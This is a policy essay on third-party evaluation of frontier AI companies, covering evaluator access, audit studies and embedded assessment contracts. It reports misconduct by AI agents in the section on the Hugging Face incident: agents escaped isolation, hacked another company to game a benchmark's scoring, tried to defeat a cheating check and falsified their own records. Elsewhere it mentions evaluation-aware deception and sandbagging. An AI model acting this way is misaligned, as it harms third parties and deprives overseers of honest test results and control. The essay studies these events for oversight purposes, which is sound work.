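Even AL1 gives evaluators at least 20 working days, far more than Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a frontier model with private weights. They relied on public information, so developers may have given more access than the researchers knew about. The Code is also open to interpretation, and following this scale would not guarantee that a company complied with the Code.

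The scale assumes that more access makes tests better, but does not specify how much better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. They varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts the auditor had, and how large a program it could train to analyse them. These measurements do not prove a general rule.

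One task was to detect lies. The researchers took transcripts in which four language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The researchers then trained small programs to tell the lies from the honest replies.

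Some of these programs received only the text of the conversation, sometimes with a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. Others also received activations from one or more of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the input and the output. Random guessing would score 0.5, and separating the lies perfectly would score 1.

| What the auditor had | Average score |
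|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to a single hidden layer did slightly better on 100 transcripts than an auditor without access did on 3,000. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the model's output. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the program 25 times larger also added little. These results suggest that a developer could compromise by showing auditors one layer and keeping the rest private. An AAL-1 audit would not include even that layer. The compromise would not suit every model, because layers further from the output also helped with Mistral, one of the four models.

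The results differed for other tasks. Auditors estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently gained more from extra queries than from seeing inside the model. An auditor trying to detect whether a developer had secretly swapped one of the model's answers for another did no better than chance when it saw only the final yes-or-no answers, however many it saw. Both tasks used small models the researchers had built themselves, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they are a reason for rules to specify access separately for each kind of audit.

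### Whether access produces evidence

With full access and all the data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from, but an average of only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, the model gave a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On those lies, the detector for the Llama model scored 0.49, about the same as chance. More data or more access sometimes made the detectors worse at spotting new kinds of lie. An auditor who had tested a detector only on the familiar kind could honestly report excellent results and still be wrong about how well it would work in practice.

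An evaluator can have a desk, a staff badge and every file it asks for, and still run tests that measure the wrong thing. Brookings, a Washington think tank, named this problem in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after leading developers had committed to letting evaluators inside. Good tests are scarce, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reported that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to agents. Yet a developer can advertise its openness as soon as the evaluators arrive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

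Evaluators can't get some kinds of evidence without private access, though access doesn't guarantee that they will find it. Apollo Research (2026) points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested and change its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well in every test and badly once people start using it. More outside tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model could pass those too. An evaluator who can read the model's reasoning, study its activations and look at how it behaves in everyday use has a better chance of noticing the deception. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming on tests comes from reading their chains of thought.

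Apollo Research has an interest in getting more access, but its argument for access as a means of getting evidence is sound. Someone still has to turn that access into findings that outsiders can use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The evaluators would start with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls on evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Readers could then at least see which tests an evaluator had run and judge whether they were the right ones.

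The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ. This could partly make up for the lack of settled standards. If two teams with the same access both think a risk is low, readers have more reason to believe it, although both teams might be relying on the same bad test. If the teams disagree, readers learn that the evidence doesn't settle the question, which a single auditor's report could easily leave out. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest judging audit quality partly by whether auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

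## The case for publishing the evidence

If two evaluators with the same access disagree, readers who see only their conclusions can't tell which is right. Publishing the evidence would let readers decide for themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, had just helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company.

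### Why there is little to verify yet

Cotra was responding to proposals that outside evaluators verify AI companies' safety commitments, including promises to slow development. Cotra considers this work useful but thinks it should not come first, because the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature and there is no settled way to measure the risk. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on this problem. Forecasts are just as uncertain, because AI that speeds up AI research might produce a sudden jump in ability. Days later Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported similar doubts about the science.

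Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove. Claims about other risks can be too vague as well. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* discusses OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but did not explain how those results led to its conclusion or what results would have changed it. An auditor could therefore confirm every score and still not know whether the conclusion was right.

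As a last premise, Cotra expects that reducing the risk for good will require shared technical standards that bind every company, including those in other countries. Nobody can write good standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well their methods work. Cotra concludes that outside evaluators should put less effort into checking claims and more into producing new evidence. Like scientists, they would form a hypothesis about a risk, look for ways to test it and publish as much of the evidence as possible. As in Buck's example of the 400 employees, readers would have to trust the evaluators' honesty but not their judgement.

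Some readers of the published evidence would work for other AI companies. Rivals find it hard to share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from papers, system cards and risk reports. These rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works. A private exchange could help, but Cotra notes that people have tried this and found it very difficult.

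Scientists outside the companies know even less, so they struggle to join debates about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company staff from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to balance safety and speed differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) supports part of this argument. It compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what to disclose about a test, and concluded that fuller reports would let more experts suggest better methods.

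Published evidence also helps people judge the evaluators. If evaluators have to show what they relied on, other scientists can spot weak evaluators, and a company will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

The argument is most convincing for judgements about risk. It is weaker for narrow factual questions, such as whether a company followed its release gate, where the public may not need to see the files. The details that help other companies may also be trade secrets or useful to attackers.

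### What METR published about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, some of the AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published the results on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

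OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the benchmark's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat. According to Defense One (2026), the investigators found the breakout much more sophisticated than people had realised.

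OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The public version still contained a good deal of evidence:

| Subject | What METR published | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reasoning | Up to 30 direct quotations, and paraphrases of others | Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts |
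| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol's name, and the fact that an internal research model did most of the work | Some of how OpenAI trained and used the research model |
| The size of the incident | Numbers of agents and messages, and a timeline | Some figures on the size and budgets of the test runs |
| Methods | Descriptions of the main analyses, with some error estimates | The prompts and code |

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations. In the public version, METR put paraphrases in curly brackets and marked passages where it was unsure what an agent had meant. It also stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* was less precise. As GovAI points out, METR removed some supporting context from that report without marking each omission.

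The most useful disclosures may be those about what METR could have missed. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then 200 more. To find out how much of the incident these covered, the investigators randomly sampled the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity.

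METR described this gap in its second draft. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much more complete set of transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that produced them. They also learned that some agents had faked parts of their own records. Readers of the final report can see how the conclusions changed as the data improved, which they couldn't have seen from a verdict alone.

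METR was equally open about its dependence on AI. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credit for this. The model missed a large amount of data in an early chart and sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

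These details make the report unusually easy to criticise, which is a strength. But Cotra overstates a little in telling careful readers that their interpretation is "about as good as mine". Readers can't check whether the quotations are typical, because the investigators and their AI assistants chose them from material that stayed private. They also can't judge how much the research model's training contributed to its behaviour. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests, but METR had agreed not to investigate this.

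The investigation was also narrow in scope, covering seven questions agreed between OpenAI and METR, nearly all about the agents' behaviour and instructions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Yet Cotra's case for publication depends partly on learning how companies manage risk. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed, and OpenAI hired advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but METR did not check the report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that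 of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

### Whether companies act on published findings

An older audit gives some reason to think that publicity changes what companies do. In 2018 the Gender Shades study reported that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who ran the study, had sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, before publicly naming the companies.

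In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
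| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their programs within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first audit. In August 2018, Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

The unnamed companies' products performed about as well as the named companies' products had before the audit. This is good evidence that naming helped, but not proof. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not tell whether those products had also improved, and five companies is a small sample.

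The record for frontier AI is less encouraging. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The reports, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own policies, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

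For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers documented some policy uptake for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

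Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or didn't credit the evaluator, would count as not having responded, and companies sometimes have security reasons to say little about a fix. The study also covered only published reports, so it can't show whether companies respond better to private ones. It does show that outsiders usually can't confirm that a company acted on a published finding. This seriously weakens the case for publication, because they can't hold a company to account if they don't know what it did.

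Raji and Buolamwini avoided the problem by measuring the products again instead of relying on the companies' own accounts. Gender Shades also had advantages that most frontier evaluations lack. It compared three rivals on one simple measure, which made it obvious who was doing worst, and the companies could evidently fix much of what it found within months. A jailbreak or a tendency to deceive users may have no known fix. Evaluators could still follow up the same way, by repeating their tests on a company's next model and publishing the change. The Belfer Center researchers call for formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

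### Models that anyone can test

Open-weight models are the easiest to audit in public. Any researcher can test one without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and others can repeat the test on the same version. The developer can't demand redactions or replace the copy researchers have downloaded. Researchers with enough computing power can also study the model's activations or train it further, which developers of closed models rarely allow.

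*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's published evaluations and labels most of those shown as partnerships with the developer. It labels the June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models "No company involvement".

But the weights reveal little about the company that made them. They don't show who can approve a release, whether staff ignored warnings, how well the company protects its other models or whether it is privately using a more capable one. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine developers for its 2026 safety index, and five completed it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Researchers could test DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models as often as they liked and still have to guess how the companies manage risk.

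A test of an open-weight model can also go out of date. Anyone can retrain a downloaded copy to remove its safeguards, so a finding that the original refuses dangerous requests is weak evidence of how the copies in circulation behave. Findings about the model's capabilities last longer, though further training and better tools can make it more capable than the test indicated.

### Teaching to the test

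Publishing a test can make it less useful. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers, and one that knows only how the scoring works can train its model to give answers that score well. In either case, the scores improve but the model may be no safer.

Models can now study the test too. During the ExploitGym runs, agents read the public paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scoring program would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. They put enormous effort into defeating this check, although OpenAI was not running it. An evaluator deciding what to publish therefore has to consider what a model might find online during the test.

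The usual answer is to publish the method and the results but keep the questions secret. CAISI did this with some of its questions when it tested GLM-5.2. The Gender Shades researchers also kept their photographs private. No company received them between the two rounds of testing, so the named companies could not have improved their scores by training on them.

Outsiders can't judge the quality of secret questions. An evaluator can help by showing the questions to independent experts, releasing a few examples, or publishing old questions after replacing them. It also has to keep the questions away from the models. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about a scoring program, and a secret set of questions might be just as likely a target.

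The kind of investigation Cotra favours is harder to prepare for, because the behaviour has already happened by the time investigators arrive. A company could still respond to a published report by training its next model to avoid only the behaviour described there. The next investigators would then need to repeat the old checks and also look for related behaviour.

A company can also avoid bad publicity by not looking for problems. It could run fewer tests, keep fewer records or decline to invite outside researchers after an incident. METR has acknowledged this risk, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR's proposal included sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, which would make a bad finding less damaging to the company. Evaluators can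 also weaken the incentive not to look by publishing a list of the tests a company did not run.

METR disclosed that concern about whether publishing would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its judgement calls while drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, though it stood by its main claims. OpenAI's cooperation is a weak guide to how other companies would behave, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and published its own timeline. A company could keep quiet much more easily about a problem nobody else can see.

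## What evaluators may publish: contract terms and first results

OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack after the victim already knew about it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more regular access, with outside evaluators working inside their companies for weeks or months at a time. These embedded evaluators can see much more than other outsiders, so what their contracts let them publish matters a great deal.

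### From the September pledges to the agreements

Amodei made the first pledge, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on September 12 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access." An employee can read internal messages, ask a colleague why a test failed, and notice problems that nobody thought to mention. But most employees have to keep what they learn confidential, so the promise did not settle how much an evaluator could publish.

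On September 22 OpenAI named four areas that it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for the work. Under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a policy.

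A week later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss what a model does inside the company before release, and they reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research wanted evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

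On October 13, Reuters reported on the negotiations over terms. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

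Anthropic said it was not publishing everything itself because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its evaluators would instead see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

OpenAI's agreements came a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that Anthropic had also signed. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

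### How the terms compare

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have each described some of the terms they work under.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, at nearly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
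| Duration | Eleven weeks for the assessment published in November | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results at all on internal-only models |
| Use of staff conversations | About 15 interviews for the November assessment | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently | Not among the terms Transluce announced |
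| Delay before publication | METR published a week after its work at Anthropic ended | OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods | OpenAI receives the report before release, and its protocols include disclosure periods |
| What the evaluator may say about gaps | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

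The last row of the table covers an evaluator's right to explain what it could not examine or publish, and how that affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". All three evaluators have some version of this right. It stops readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one, though it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

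The ban on removing a finding just because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce, because embarrassing evidence is often confidential too. Suppose a training log shows that a model tried to switch off a monitor. OpenAI could object that the log reveals how it trains its models, and Apollo would struggle to prove that embarrassment was the real reason. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and tell readers that OpenAI had removed the evidence.

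The rule on staff conversations also gives OpenAI a good deal of control. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a team turned off its monitoring for a week to save computing power, Apollo can look for records that show the gap and publish if it finds them. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to formally attest that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

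There are reasonable grounds for this rule, because the engineer might be wrong or might be repeating someone else's story, and a check would catch the mistake. But to ask for the attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. The rule could therefore expose the engineer to the company while keeping the information from the public, which is nearly the opposite of what NASA's aviation scheme does.

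The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one such model but can publish only what it learns about released ones, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could not publish the result. It would have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. The committee has more power than the public to make OpenAI fix a problem, but outsiders would not know to ask about it.

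OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

METR's work at OpenAI covers a narrower subject than its work at Anthropic. In its first assessment, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment, this one of the monitors.

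Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than to that of an auditor reporting to the public.

### Do the agreements meet the evaluators' own conditions?

The AI Evaluator Forum letter called on companies to give evaluators full editorial control. None of the three agreements in the table grants this without qualification. Transluce says it has editorial control of its report but lists two important restrictions. An evaluator in that position can choose its own words and reach its own conclusions, but the company can still decide which supporting facts readers may see.

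The agreements do better on the letter's call for evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. In them, it will describe its methods and the questions it could not assess. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard the Forum published.

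Both companies have also brought in several organisations, as the letter asked. But OpenAI gave each of its four a different focus, so readers will have few chances to compare their answers to the same question. Apollo's and Transluce's work may overlap, since both plan to look at alignment evaluations. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, for example, readers would have reason to doubt a favourable Apollo conclusion that relied on similar tests.

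Critics mostly object that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

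OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request a statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be true. Raw chains of thought and saved versions of unreleased models give deep technical access that outsiders have rarely had. But Altman promised access comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says it does not have that. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker, since Transluce was already using the AEF-1 standard when OpenAI made that point. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but he called it a retreat from Altman's pledge and hoped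 it would lead to something better.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules about staff conversations followed a dispute over the same subject. Weeks before announcing the agreements, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, amid accusations that they had shared confidential information with METR.

If the accusation is true, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act. METR had agreed that the company could remove non-public information from its report on the Hugging Face attack. Such an agreement only works if the company knows what its staff have told the evaluator. An employee who shares more than the company has approved also risks exposing information that may belong to customers or colleagues.

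Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety and mission committees. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required, and each described a different situation.

- Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies as the work went on. Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.
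- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He had discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked OpenAI to end that access when she no longer needed it. The IT department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

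They also denied leaking to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They described rumours about a board-level memo that OpenAI had never raised with them.

The letter doesn't include the messages or policies that an outsider would need to check it, but some of the facts should be easy to establish. METR knows what it received from Korbak, and OpenAI has the policies that applied at the time and a record of Wang's request. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the letter addressed, could examine this evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential information. A finding that Korbak broke a clear written rule would support OpenAI. If the rule was introduced only after he shared the material, the dismissal would be much harder to defend.

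The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI still works with METR but gives its assessors less access than Altman had promised. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals contributed to this. Koch (2026) argued more broadly in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the danger of self-policing.

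Whoever is right, the case probably affects what employees will tell evaluators. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about contact with outsiders. With a list of approved staff, employees at least know whether they may speak, which is one of the things the letter asked OpenAI to make clear. But if an employee who isn't on the list thinks a manager is hiding a problem and approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must now involve the company first.

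### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the first major result from embedded work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. If models help build better models, which then help even more, progress could become much too fast for the company's safety work or any government to keep up.

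METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting before the September pledges. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. They saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

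METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

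The estimate depends heavily on METR's method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might arise because its estimates for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

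Someone who read only these numbers could reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled. METR had more evidence, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and most of that evidence is missing from the public version. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

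### What METR could say about the missing evidence

METR's unredacted report contains the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR added a table to the public version listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR said that the table, or a note elsewhere in the report, covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

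METR's finding on bottlenecks shows why this kind of notice helps. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI progress from accelerating further over the next year, such as a shortage of computing power that more AI labour can't fix. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Readers who saw only the conclusion might think METR had hardly looked for bottlenecks. If they know about the redaction, they can see that METR did the analysis and that accepting the result means trusting METR's judgement.

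A list of missing evidence doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR was cautious about the private material. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

This uncertainty is a reason to show the evidence to more people. A second reader may notice an explanation of ambiguous evidence that the first one missed, but adds little when a document plainly states that 400 employees can copy the model weights. Anthropic still has a serious reason for secrecy. If its data shows which training methods work best, publishing it could help rivals move faster, and METR itself found that development is already accelerating. But secrecy would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders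 can't tell how much each motive mattered in any particular redaction.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

An example from a few months earlier shows how much a public version can leave out. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this. For example, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was twice as fast as it would be without AI.

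Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly 2 than as below 2.

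The number 2 matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic reaches that threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause of the faster progress.

| What someone read | What it contained | What they could reasonably infer |
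|---|---|---|
| The public report | AI had not yet doubled the speed of research | Anthropic was below 2, by an unknown margin |
| The private report | A central estimate just below 2, with a plausible chance of being above it | Anthropic was close to 2 and might have passed it |
| METR's calculation | One leading indicator at 1.97 | On that indicator, the result was too close to 2 to call |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of AI research that precisely. METR's later estimate had a margin of error many times larger than that difference. The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and one indicator doesn't prove that the guess was wrong. But a reader would naturally have concluded that the company was confident of being below 2, and the private report shows that it wasn't.

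Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out that doubt. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hide the measurements behind its estimate, but it could have withheld them all and still published "we might already be above 2", since a rival could not learn how to train a model from that sentence.

METR reached a similar view of the report as a whole. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public report in August had little reason to suspect.

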